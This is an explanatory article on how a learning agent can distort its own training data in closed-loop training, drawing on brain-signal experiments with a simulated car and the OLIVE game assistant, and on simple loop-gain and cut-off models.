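# Feedback loops between a learning agent and its user's attention in closed-loop training

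## What is closed-loop training, and where does the user's attention enter it?

In closed-loop training, a machine-learning system learns from people's responses to its own behaviour. The system acts, a person responds, the responses become new training data, and the retrained system acts again. Open-loop training instead uses human data collected beforehand, or at least independently of the behaviour the system is learning. Closed loops occur in brain-computer interfaces, robots, recommender systems and language-model products. In all of them, the system partly determines its own training data, because it affects what the person sees, and people respond mostly to what they notice.

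### The parts of the loop

In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car on decoded brain and eye signals so that it learned which roadside objects interest its passenger. The car's driving software is the *agent*, which acts and learns. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as whether to speed up, hold speed or slow down given the road ahead. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens after an action. The car might receive points for keeping a safe distance from traffic, and more points while something the passenger likes is in view. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

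Nobody can write down a formula for one passenger's interests, so that part of the reward has to come from the passenger. The example is therefore a case of *human-in-the-loop training*, in which a person's knowledge or reactions guide the agent's learning. But reinforcement learning usually needs far more trials than a person will sit through. Poole and Lee (2021) also note in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that capturing human feedback continuously can be expensive or impractical. Engineers therefore often train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human approval from a limited set of responses and then supplies the reward while the agent trains.

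With these parts in place, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. **Policy.** The car approaches a statue and, following its current policy, slows down.
2. **Exposure.** The statue stays in view for five seconds instead of four.
3. **Attention.** The passenger looks up from a phone and notices the statue, or doesn't.
4. **Signal.** Sensors record the passenger's gaze, pupil size and brain response.
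5. **Dataset.** The recording joins the earlier ones, with a label such as "interesting".
6. **Updated policy.** The car retrains on the larger dataset and approaches the next statue differently, which changes the exposure again.

Exposure affects the signal through the passenger's attention. The car controls exposure directly but has less control over attention, since a statue can stay in view for a long time without the passenger looking at it. The car's behaviour can also draw attention by itself. People tend to look up when a car brakes, so a decoder might attribute to the statue a response that the braking caused.

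In open-loop training, there is no path from the updated policy back to the person. The agent gets only recordings of how the passenger once reacted to something, perhaps a scripted drive. It may still practise millions of times in a simulator against a frozen reward model, and its policy may change completely, but none of this adds a new human response. The dataset can be wrong about the passenger, and the agent can learn to exploit those mistakes, but its driving can't add new ones to the dataset.

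In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call a loop closed when a system's output feeds back as input to one of its components. They borrow their definitions from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. Retraining on new data does not close the loop if the data would have been the same whatever the system decided. They call that arrangement open-loop with memory. A car that retrains every night on recordings from a different, human-driven car fits that description.

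### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Researchers on neural interfaces use the same terms differently. A neural interface has a decoder, a model that translates brain or muscle activity into commands for a cursor or a prosthesis. Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018), in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, describe open-loop sessions as recording sessions in which the user gets no feedback on the decoder's output. In closed-loop control, the user sees the output and can react to it. Brain patterns recorded in the two conditions differ.

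A session in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* includes a stage that fits only one of the two meanings of closed-loop. Participants first watched a cursor move by itself while they imagined or attempted the movement, and the researchers calibrated the decoder on those recordings. Next, the participants steered the cursor with some computer assistance, and the researchers recalibrated the decoder on the new data. Finally, the researchers froze the decoder and the participants steered unaided. This last stage is closed-loop in the neural-interface sense because the user watches the cursor and corrects it, but the decoder is no longer being retrained.

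A model's decisions can also shape its training data when the people affected never see its output. In predictive policing, an example from Pagan and colleagues, police patrol the neighbourhoods a model selects, and the model is then retrained on the crime they record.

Some systems have both properties. In the co-adaptive protocol of *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control* (2024), the controller updates while the user watches the resulting movement and adjusts. Such a controller can therefore train only while the user is present, whereas engineers can reuse open-loop recordings later. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, notes that mutual adaptation can improve control but can also destabilise it, amplify bias and obscure what the decoder is picking up.

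The passenger's car can also have either property. If a frozen policy drives the car, the passenger reacts to its behaviour, but the training is still open-loop. Closed-loop training requires those reactions to affect the next policy.

A user's responses need not reach the learning agent at once. Many systems learn in rounds, an arrangement known as growing-batch learning. *MBCAL* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, splits each round into two stages. A fixed policy π_k interacts with users and gathers a dataset D_k, and then training on that dataset produces the next policy, π_{k+1}. The agent does not learn while users interact with it, but the loop still closes across rounds because D_{k+1} records responses to a policy that D_k helped to form. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point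 out that a few such cycles are feasible in real settings where continual learning is not, though the data are less varied and of lower quality.

Rounds range in length from hours to months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that most language model providers train on static datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months. Cursor, a code editor, took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocompletion model to users and collect their responses for the next training step. For Composer, Cursor's coding model, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports about five hours. A technical reason for short rounds is that the update rule Jain describes is valid only for data that the current policy generated, and every update makes the existing data slightly stale.

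Delay also affects the person who gives the feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes trainers who must keep correcting an unwanted action for a long time before they see any change, which can make training unstable. Feedback loops that take months to complete are also harder to recognise.

### Four ways an agent alters its own data

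An agent in closed-loop training can change its data by several routes, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

The **selection effect** changes which things the person responds to at all. Suppose a few noisy recordings suggest that murals bore the passenger, and the car begins to take streets without murals. The passenger then has no murals to react to, so no later recording can contradict the early ones. More data from the same policy won't help, so the car has to drive past some murals anyway.

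Cursor's autocompletion model shows the same effect in a product. In Jain's simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. A policy that maximises this reward shows nothing when *p* is below 25%, and it gets no acceptances or rejections for the suggestions it withholds. The actual model, trained with a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Some of that gain may reflect a change in which suggestions users saw.

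The **measurement effect** changes the recorded signal without changing the person's opinion. Suppose a statue is visible along 40 metres of road. At 10 metres per second it stays in view for four seconds, and a passenger who looks at it half the time looks for two. If the car slows to 8 metres per second, the statue stays in view for five seconds and the passenger looks for two and a half. Dwell time, meaning time spent looking, has gone up by 25% with no change in interest. If the car treats looking time as interest, it will raise its estimate and slow down further. How far this goes depends on the loop gain, which is how much a one-unit change in the estimate changes the next reading through the car's own behaviour. In this simple case, the car can correct for the effect by dividing looking time by time in view, which gives one half at both speeds.

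The **judgement effect** changes the standard by which the person judges the agent. A passenger may praise a moderately firm stop after a week of jerky driving but complain about the same stop after a week of smooth driving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which whether people's feedback was positive or negative depended on how the learner had been behaving. Correcting for exposure does not remove this effect, because the passenger saw the stop both times. The dataset needs to record what the passenger had grown used to, or the question has to change, for example by asking the passenger to compare two stops.

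With **preference change**, the agent alters what the person wants. A passenger who didn't care about statues becomes fond of them after the car drives slowly past them every morning. The sensors then accurately measure a real fondness, so the data contain no error for a statistical correction to remove. Someone has to decide whether the car should serve the earlier tastes or the later ones, and whether it was entitled to influence them.

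Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the component that the decision alters, and most of the four effects have a counterpart in their scheme. Their sampling loop, which changes who remains in the system, and their "ML model" loop, which changes which cases enter the training data, are both forms of selection. Their feature loop changes a person's observable traits, and their individual loop changes the person. One of their examples of a feature loop is viewing time on a recommender system, which depends on what the system has suggested even if nobody's interests change. The judgement effect has no category of its own but is closest to their outcome loop, where a decision changes the result before anyone records it.

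They also simulated these loops in a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. When users who got no recommendation left the platform, the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. When recommendations shifted users' opinions, the opinions polarised. But when recommendations changed only the measured feature, the loop corrected the system's initial error, an underestimate of one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 50,000 steps. That last result assumes that each new observation carries accurate information about the user's interest, which isn't true of the slowing car, because its readings depend on its own speed.

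It is hard to separate the effects using closed-loop data. If the passenger looks at statues for longer after a month, the cause could be slower driving or a new fondness for statues, and the record of looking times fits both. Waggoner (2026) makes a related point in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, about an experiment in which a person and a muscle-signal decoder adapted to each other. He argues that the estimation procedure recovers how the pair behaves jointly but does not, in general, determine how the person adapts. Separating the causes requires some extra variation, such as a few drives at a speed set without using the car's estimate.

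### Explicit and implicit feedback

How far an agent can distort its data also depends on the kind of signal. *Explicit feedback* is what a person gives deliberately, such as a rating, correction or button press. *Implicit feedback* is what a system infers from behaviour or physiology, including gaze, clicks and brain responses. Terminology varies. Poole and Lee call brain signals "intrinsic" feedback and reserve "implicit" for social cues such as facial expressions.

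Implicit signals are attractive because they require no effort from the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses error-related potentials, which are involuntary brain responses to a perceived mistake, so the person can evaluate a robot without interrupting its task. Explicit feedback can be misleading too, and the judgement effect may distort a rating as easily as a glance. But a passenger who rates a statue has at least had to think about it, while an implicit signal does not guarantee that the person thought about what is being evaluated. Many implicit signals are also partly measurements of attention.

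Psychologists associate the P300, a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, with attention and surprise, for example, and Poole and Lee note that its size depends on how rare the stimulus is. A car that seeks out streets full of statues makes statues common, and could change the passenger's response to them even if the passenger likes them as much as before. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats every piece of feedback as a measurement conditional on the state of the human, the interface and the agent. For the car, that would mean storing each brain response with the car's speed, the time the statue was in view and, if possible, where the passenger was looking. Without that context, a weak response from a bored passenger can look much like one from a passenger who was reading a message.

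## What have experiments with passengers' and players' brain signals shown?

An agent can learn from brain signals what a person is looking for. One recent system does this live, while its own cues influence where the person looks. It is still unknown whether that influence makes the brain signals more or less accurate. Paul Sajda's group at Columbia University ran the two main experiments. In the first, a simulated car learned from old recordings, and in the second, an assistant in a shooting game learned from its player during play.

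### How the car learned from recordings

Shih and colleagues took their brain data from an earlier study, in which people rode through a grid of virtual streets and counted the objects in one category, such as grand pianos. The experimenters chose the category, so the "interest" that the car later responded to was closer to the attention people pay to things they are counting than to a taste for pianos. But this also meant the researchers knew the right answer for every object and could count the decoder's mistakes, which they couldn't have done with a passenger's private tastes.

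The decoder used three measurements:

- EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp, from 100 milliseconds to one second after the person's eyes landed on an object
- pupil size over three seconds
- gaze time, meaning how long the person looked

The researchers cut the EEG into nine slices and the pupil trace into six, and fitted weights that best separated the counted objects from the rest. A logistic regression then combined the results into one score per object. The researchers labeled objects that scored more than one standard deviation above the average as *targets* and the others as *non-targets*.

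People had looked at only some of the objects, so a computer-vision system used image similarity to label the rest. It linked each object to the ones it resembled, removed the objects that looked least like the others from the target set, and added similar-looking objects that the decoder had missed. It then spread the corrected labels to objects nobody had looked at. A few brain responses could be enough to label a whole virtual town, provided that the things a person cares about look alike.

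The car then practised in simulation behind a lead car that braked and accelerated at random. Objects stood in 40% of the side alleys, with one target for every three non-targets. The reward had four values:

- +1 for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind the lead car
- −10 for leaving that range, which also ended the drive
- +3 when an object labelled as a target was in view
- −1 when an object labelled as a non-target was in view

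The car's input was an overhead map that showed each object as a marker whose brightness gave the object's true category. The car therefore did not have to recognise pianos, only to learn from the rewards which brightness was worth slowing down for.

After training, targets stayed within visual range of the car about 20% longer than non-targets. This dwell time doesn't measure looking, and Shih and colleagues report no drives in which a participant rode in the trained car. They showed that the car gave a simulated passenger more opportunity to look at targets, but not whether a real passenger would use or enjoy that opportunity.

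The car learned the preference for eight of the ten participants. Shih and colleagues attribute the two failures to poor decoding. A target earned +3 when the decoder classified it correctly and −1 when it didn't, for an average reward of 4 × (true-positive rate) − 1. The average for a non-target was 4 × (false-positive rate) − 1. Poor decoding brings the two rates closer together, which shrinks the difference in reward between targets and non-targets.

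| Participant | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average reward, target | Average reward, non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learned) | 0.83 | 0.01 | 2.34 | −0.95 |
| 2 (failed) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| 8 (failed) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.00 | 2.96 |

For participants 2 and 8, the system labelled nearly everything a target, so the car gained almost as much by slowing down for a non-target as for a target. In a control run with both rates set to 0.5, targets and non-targets were equally valuable, and the car treated them alike. This suggests that the 20% difference came from the labels rather than from another feature of the simulation.

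### Why the car's training was open-loop

All the labels existed before the first training drive, and the agent received no new brain responses during training. Collecting responses throughout training would have been impractical because the published training curves run to about 100 hours.

The researchers simulated decoding errors by drawing a new random number each time an object came into range to decide whether the reward would be right or wrong. At a false-positive rate of 2%, every non-target produced a wrong reward about one time in fifty, and its average reward over many drives stayed clearly negative. With fixed labels, about one non-target in fifty would instead have the wrong label on every drive, and a car that could tell objects apart would slow down for it every time. Because the errors were redrawn, no particular mistake could become entrenched. The experiment therefore shows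 that a car can learn from noisy labels, but it can't show what happens when an error affects the data behind the next label.

Shih and colleagues expected closing the loop to help, but they did not test this. They argued that once the car slows down for interesting objects, the passenger is more likely to attend to those objects on a later drive. The decoder should then become more accurate, and the better labels could pass through the image-similarity step and train the car again. They wrote that the car slows down for "non-targets", apparently by mistake, since the argument only works for targets.

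This is partly plausible. A passenger with more time is more likely to look at an object, and a longer look allows the pupil response to run its full three seconds. But the decoder uses only the first second of EEG after the eyes land on the object, so a slower car adds little to the EEG signal if the passenger would have looked at it anyway.

Gaze time is a problem for the hypothesis because it is an input to the classifier and the policy changes viewing time, which can cause the measurement effect. If the system wrongly labels a mural as a target, the car slows down and the passenger looks at the mural for longer. The longer gaze would then count as evidence for the label in a classifier fitted on earlier drives, where speed did not depend on the labels. Whether the mistake then grows or fades depends on the loop gain. The image-similarity step could remove a single mislabelled mural that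 looks unlike the other targets, but if the system mislabelled a group of similar murals, it could spread the error to more of them.

### Brain-signal work since then

Several research groups returned to brain-based training in 2025 and 2026, mostly using recorded responses. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from people driving in a virtual-reality simulator as the car ahead braked without warning. With usable data from 20 drivers, they trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would provoke a strong brain response. They used this prediction as a penalty in the reward of a self-driving agent, which learned to avoid situations that had startled or taxed the drivers. The researchers present not needing live EEG as an advantage, but it also keeps the training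 open-loop.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used a public dataset of brain signals from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. The study used responses decoded from these signals to adjust the reward of a different, simulated robot arm. With a moderate weight on the brain signal, the arm's average success rate was 0.37, compared with 0.22 without it, though results varied widely. With a larger weight, the rate fell to 0.14 and the arm became overcautious. A noisy human signal can therefore reduce performance even without a feedback loop to amplify it.

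A team at Tufts University uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow in the brain with light. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks. They tried only to classify how well the agent was doing, as a first step towards training one. The follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used such recordings in training a simulated robot. Learning improved when the brain signal was used to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was, but adding the signal to the reward had little or no effect. The team left real-time use to future work. Real-time use would be harder with fNIRS than with EEG because the blood-flow response lags events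 by five to seven seconds, and by then the agent may be doing something else.

### OLIVE, a live closed loop

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior*, trained an agent on live brain signals. Their system, OLIVE, assists the player of a shooting game in an extended-reality headset. The player defends a mothership against a mixed fleet of five ship types, one of which is the enemy and makes up about 30% of the ships. The player sees the enemy type before each round, but OLIVE has to infer it from what the player does.

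Shots alone give OLIVE little information. Players recognise many enemies that they never shoot, because there are more ships than anyone can deal with, the gun takes a second to recharge, and hitting a friendly ship is penalised more than missing an enemy. OLIVE uses EEG to detect some of that recognition from the player's first glance at each ship.

For every ship, OLIVE keeps an estimate of the probability that it is an enemy. It adds up the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the ship is an enemy divided by the probability that it isn't:

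log-odds = starting value + visual evidence + shot evidence + EEG evidence

The starting value reflects the 30% share of enemies. The visual evidence comes from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. CLIP's weights stay fixed, and OLIVE adjusts only a "virtual prompt", a set of numbers that replaces a written description of the enemy. OLIVE therefore applies what it learns from one ship to others that look like it.

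If the player shoots a ship, OLIVE adds log(α/β) to the log-odds that the ship is an enemy, where α is the estimated chance that the player shoots an enemy and β the estimated chance that the player shoots a friendly ship. With the initial values of 0.85 and 0.15, one shot multiplies the odds by 5.7, enough on its own to raise a probability of 30% to about 71%. OLIVE adds nothing if the player doesn't shoot, because the player may not have reached that ship yet.

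The EEG evidence comes from a decoder that the researchers train for each player before the game, while the player counts targets in still pictures. During the game, only the first sufficiently long fixation on a ship counts, so looking at it again can't raise the estimate. This *first-fixation rule* removes the car's loop through gaze time. OLIVE doesn't use gaze time, and it leaves out pupil size because explosions and flashes in the game changed the players' pupils too much. Li and colleagues mention both as possible additions, but adding gaze time would bring the loop back.

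One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The player shoots a ship or looks at a new one.
2. OLIVE recalculates the probabilities and shifts them all together so that they still average 30%.
3. It re-estimates how informative the player's shots and EEG responses have been.
4. It adjusts the virtual prompt by one small step, so that the visual scores agree better with the current probabilities.
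5. The new probabilities change the cues on the display, which influence where the player looks and shoots next.

OLIVE shows no cues when its estimates are too close together to separate the ships, meaning that the 90th percentile is less than 0.01 above the median. Otherwise, ships above the median get faint cues and the four highest-ranked ships get strong ones. A line at the edge of the view points towards a ship that is out of sight, and a coloured outline marks one that is visible. *Aim assist* also lets the player destroy a highlighted ship by pulling the trigger while aiming within 20 degrees of it.

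Li and colleagues prove that the update can't drive all the estimates to zero or count a shot as evidence that a ship is friendly. Neither property guarantees that OLIVE picks the right ships because, as they write, "a model can be stably wrong". They therefore judge OLIVE against the game's record of which ships are enemies. OLIVE reaches *guidance convergence* when its four top-ranked ships are all enemies and the selection stays largely the same for at least ten seconds.

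### Replay and live play

Li and colleagues first tested OLIVE on recorded shots and EEG from 57 players. It reached guidance convergence in 96.8% of rounds, after 28.3 seconds on average. In a second study, 46 of those players returned, and OLIVE ran live for some of them. It reached convergence in 99.4% of rounds, but took 74.5 seconds to do so.

The comparison doesn't establish that closing the loop made OLIVE more reliable but slower, because other conditions changed too. Live rounds lasted 120 seconds instead of 90, which left more time to converge. Destroyed ships reappeared at once, so OLIVE faced a fleet that kept changing. The returning players were also more experienced, and the game became harder as they did well. Li and colleagues attribute the longer times to these demands. They suggest that live collaboration may also produce richer evidence, but the comparison can't separate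 that effect from the other changes.

Even the recordings may not be entirely free of guidance. Li and colleagues describe the first study as a test before any live deployment, but quote one of its participants talking about following the agent later on.

The EEG also appeared more important in the replay than in the second study's live play. On recordings, adding EEG to shots raised the convergence rate from 79.0% to 96.8%. In live play, the version that used only shots reached 97.1% and needed 76.2 seconds, hardly longer than the full version. Live play may have supplied enough shots to make the EEG less necessary.

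A third study found a clearer benefit from EEG. Partway through each 200-second round, the enemy type changed without warning. Former enemies flew away, and a type that had been friendly began to attack. Both versions of OLIVE found the new enemy in every round. The version with EEG took 53.8 seconds on average and the shots-only version took 68.5 seconds, a statistically significant difference. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to players' brain responses, which begin to change as soon as players recognise the new enemy, before they have shot any. The result fits that explanation, but each group had only ten players.

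This is also the best evidence that OLIVE can correct a wrong estimate it has been acting on. After the switch, its estimates and cues favoured the wrong ships, but the player's behaviour still corrected them. However, the player had a lot of help from outside the loop. The ships' behaviour and the score changed, and destroyed ships gave off red smoke if they were enemies and green smoke if they were friendly. There are no comparable outside signals when a car misjudges its passenger's taste.

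### Did the players do better?

Li and colleagues measured how many enemies players destroyed per second in the first three and last three rounds of a session. In the third study, they counted only the new enemy type after each switch. A comparison group received cues based on the game's own correct answers.

| Assistance | Second study, early | Second study, late | Third study, early | Third study, late |
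|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.209 | 0.233 |
| OLIVE, shots only | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.215 | 0.249 |
| OLIVE, shots and EEG | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.196 | 0.266 |
| Correct answers | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.360 | 0.406 |

The main result of the second study is that players with the full version improved most over the session, by 0.031 kills per second, and only their improvement differed significantly from zero. But they finished at 0.108 kills per second, below the 0.126 of players without assistance. In a 120-second round, that is about 13 kills compared with 15.

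Li and colleagues focus on improvement because players differ so much in skill. They balanced the groups by skill beforehand, but the players with OLIVE still started lower and had more room to improve. The group with the full version improved by 0.017 more than the unaided group. Combining the reported errors gives a standard error of roughly 0.010 for this difference, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The group with the correct answers did worst, so something other than the quality of the guidance must have affected these totals. Chance could be part of it, since each group had only 8 to 12 players.

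The third study is more favourable. Players with the full version finished ahead of the unaided group and improved more, by 0.070 compared with 0.024. They also improved twice as much as the shots-only group, although that difference is less than two standard errors. Assistance seems to have helped players adapt to a change of enemy, but how much the EEG itself contributed remains uncertain.

Players also came to rely on the cues. After each round, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the assistant to decide where to look. The average rating was 3.90 with EEG and 2.99 with shots only in the second study, and 4.23 and 3.44 in the third. In the third study, reliance on the version with EEG grew by about 0.07 points per round, while reliance on the shots-only version declined. Li and colleagues treat this growth as increasing trust in a useful partner, and it may well be. Growing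 reliance also gave the assistant more influence, as a session went on, over which ships produced its next EEG readings.

### Which loops remain in OLIVE?

The first-fixation rule limits each ship to one EEG reading, but the cues influence which ships get one. A line at the edge of the view leads the player to turn towards a ship that OLIVE already ranks highly, so ships with low estimates receive fewer first fixations. Every new ship of a favoured type also brings a new first fixation, so readings can still accumulate for that type.

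OLIVE's partial remedy is a second virtual camera that steers towards parts of the sky neither camera has covered recently. It supplies images of ships the player hasn't looked at, but not the player's reactions to them, so OLIVE relies on those ships' resemblance to others.

The cues may also change the brain response. A red outline makes a ship stand out, and a player who trusts the assistant may take the ship for an enemy at first glance. The decoder is meant to detect whether the player believes that a ship is an enemy. If the outline created that belief, even a perfect decoder would partly return OLIVE's own estimate, and OLIVE would add it to the log-odds as if it were independent evidence. Li and colleagues trained the decoder on pictures without such cues, so the training data can't show how much an outline affects the response.

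Aim assist creates a similar problem for shots. To hit an ordinary ship, the player has to fire a projectile that reaches it, though the game bends the projectile's path slightly towards nearby ships. A highlighted ship needs only rough aim and a pull of the trigger. A player who intends to shoot is therefore more likely to hit a ship that OLIVE has already picked out. The update rule treats every hit as a positive label, whether or not it was assisted. If a hesitant player fires at a friendly ship because it is highlighted, the label is wrong and appears to confirm the highlight.

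The reliability estimates don't obviously protect against this, though they work well against a player who shoots erratically. OLIVE has no access to the correct answers during play, so it estimates the player's reliability from how well the shots agree with its current probabilities. A player who shoots mostly highlighted ships will get a high estimate, whether they recognised the enemies or just followed the outlines, and their next shot could then carry more weight.

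These effects are possible, but the high live convergence rate shows that they didn't usually lead OLIVE to settle on the wrong ships. Players knew the enemy type at the start of each round, and mistakes brought visible penalties. OLIVE also clears its estimates for individual ships between rounds, although it keeps the virtual prompt and the reliability estimates. A weaker version of the loop could still have slowed correction or made OLIVE's probabilities overconfident, which the convergence rate would hardly reveal.

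Li and colleagues don't report a test that would settle the matter, in either the main text or the appendices. They don't compare EEG responses to cued and uncued ships, or repeat the analysis with assisted shots left out of the update. Another test would be to run OLIVE silently on the shots and EEG of the unaided players in the second study, who played the same 120-second rounds without any cues. This would show how OLIVE performs in that setting when it can't influence its own data, and would be a much fairer comparison with the live result than the 90-second recordings.

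The researchers also looked for the brain response that follows when people notice their own errors. If it appeared reliably after a player hit a friendly ship, OLIVE could use it to cancel a false label that aim assist had helped create. In recordings from 38 players, the average response to such hits did not differ significantly from the response to correct hits, and the difference was in the opposite direction from usual. For now, OLIVE treats a mistaken hit as evidence that the ship was an enemy, even when the player has just seen it go down in green smoke.

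## When does the loop correct an error, and when does it reinforce it?

Pagan and colleagues conclude from their classification that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. A small model of the passenger's car illustrates what determines which of these happens. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't come from an experiment.

### A loop with a constant gain

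Let *t* be the passenger's true interest in statues and *b* the car's current estimate of it. The higher the estimate, the more the car slows down and the longer the passenger looks. The car therefore reads *t* + *Gb* instead of *t*, where *G* is the loop gain. If *G* is 0.5, raising the estimate by 0.1 raises the next reading by 0.05, even though the passenger's true interest hasn't changed.

After each round, the car moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading. The update rate *a* sets how far:

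next *b* = (1 − *a*)*b* + *a*(*t* + *Gb*)

The estimate stops changing when it equals the reading that it produces. Setting *b* = *t* + *Gb* gives a resting value, or fixed point, of *t*/(1 − *G*). Subtracting this value from both sides of the update rule shows how fast the car gets there: each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *a*(1 − *G*). With an update rate of 0.5, the results are:

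| Loop gain *G* | Resting estimate | Share of the distance left after each round | Rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *t* | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2*t* | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 10*t* | 0.95 | 13.5 |

Suppose the passenger's true interest is 0.3, the gain is 0.5, and some bad early recordings put the estimate at 0.9. The next two estimates are about 0.83 and 0.77, and later ones approach 0.6. A car that starts with an estimate of 0.1 also ends up at 0.6. The loop therefore removes the starting error, but it settles at twice the passenger's true interest. Further recordings can't reduce that exaggeration, because every one of them includes the effect of the car's slowing.

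At a gain of 1, the reading always exceeds the estimate by *t*, so the estimate climbs by the same amount every round. Above 1, the climb accelerates. A real car would reach a limit, since it can't go slower than standing still. By then, everything the passenger finds even slightly interesting would have the same maximum score, so the scores would no longer show which things the passenger likes most.

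When the gain is below 1, the loop exaggerates differences between the passenger's interests but keeps their order. With a gain of 0.5, true interests of 0.2 and 0.4 become estimates of 0.4 and 0.8. This does little harm if the car only needs to identify which object the passenger prefers. It matters more if the car weighs viewing time against arriving on time, because it will accept too much delay to view statues.

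Even the order of the estimates is guaranteed to be correct only if the gain is the same for every object. Suppose the car can slow down a lot on the quiet road by the statues, giving a gain of 0.5, while traffic near the murals keeps the gain at 0.2. A true interest of 0.3 in statues then becomes an estimate of 0.6, and a true interest of 0.4 in murals becomes 0.5, which reverses their order.

The gain can also be negative. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) contrasts two cases. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, whereas a navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. The car's gain would be negative if the passenger grew tired of statues as the car sought out more of them. At a gain of −0.5, the estimate would settle at two-thirds of the true interest,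 so the loop would shrink differences instead of exaggerating them.

A strongly negative gain causes overshooting. If the gain is −1.5 and the car adopts each new reading in full (*a* = 1), each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last. An update rate of 0.5 prevents this growth, since each round then leaves a quarter of the previous distance. But no update rate helps when the gain is 1 or more, because smaller steps only slow the climb.

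### A car with two speeds

Many systems act on a cut-off instead of responding in proportion. OLIVE, for example, gives strong cues to its four highest-ranked ships. Suppose the car slows for an object whose last reading exceeded 0.5, and slowing adds 0.2 to the next reading.

The passenger's true interest in a mural is 0.35, but one faulty recording leads the car to label it a target. On the next drive, the car slows down for the mural and reads 0.55, which is above the cut-off, so the mural keeps its label. The passenger's true interest in a nearby fountain is 0.45, but the car has never labelled it a target. The car passes the fountain at full speed, reads 0.45 and leaves it unlabelled. The car now slows down for the mural but not for the fountain, which the passenger prefers.

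An object with a true interest above 0.5 gets the label even at full speed, and one below 0.3 loses it even when the car slows down. Between 0.3 and 0.5, either label reinforces itself, so the outcome depends on what happened first.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because a thousand more drives would only give more precise estimates of the same readings, 0.55 for the mural and 0.45 for the fountain. Extra data can even make the mistake harder to undo, since averaging reduces the random errors that can correct it. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fountain has a 31% chance of exceeding the cut-off on any drive. Once the car slows down for it, the expected reading rises to 0.65, and the chance of losing the label is 7%. Over many drives, the fountain is labelled a target about 82% of the time. The same calculation gives 18% for the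 mural, so random errors eventually put the two objects in roughly the right order.

If the car instead averages 100 readings before each decision, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the fountain's chance of being promoted falls below one in a million per decision. Averaging, the usual remedy for noisy data, therefore makes the wrong labels practically permanent in this case.

The loop gain in this version is zero almost everywhere. If the estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the car behaves as before. If it rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the next reading goes up by 0.2, which is a gain of 10 over that narrow range. Measuring the gain only for clear favourites would therefore miss the loop.

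### When longer viewing only reduces noise

Closing the loop helps if a longer view makes the attention reading more precise without raising it. Shih and colleagues hoped for something like this when they predicted that a car would collect more accurate data if it slowed down, but their classifier also used gaze time, which slowing can inflate.

The loop can correct a false positive if the mistake makes the car slow down on the next drive and get more looks. Averaging independent looks divides the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, by the square root of the number of looks, so four looks halve it. Suppose the standard error of a single look is 0.2 and the cut-off is still 0.5. A mural with a true interest of 0.35 will appear to be a target on about 23% of first looks. If the car slows down and gets four looks on the next drive, the chance of repeating the mistake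 falls to 7%.

However, the looks have to be independent. A single look four times as long may have the same glare or distraction throughout, in which case it would reduce the error by less than half.

The loop doesn't correct false negatives in the same way. A fountain with a true interest of 0.65 has the same 23% chance of initially falling below the cut-off. If the car then avoids fountains, the selection effect makes the mistake persist.

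Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They wanted to explain why people and organisations appear to avoid risk and resist change. They show that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. An option with variable results is more likely to give a first result so bad that the learner stops trying it.

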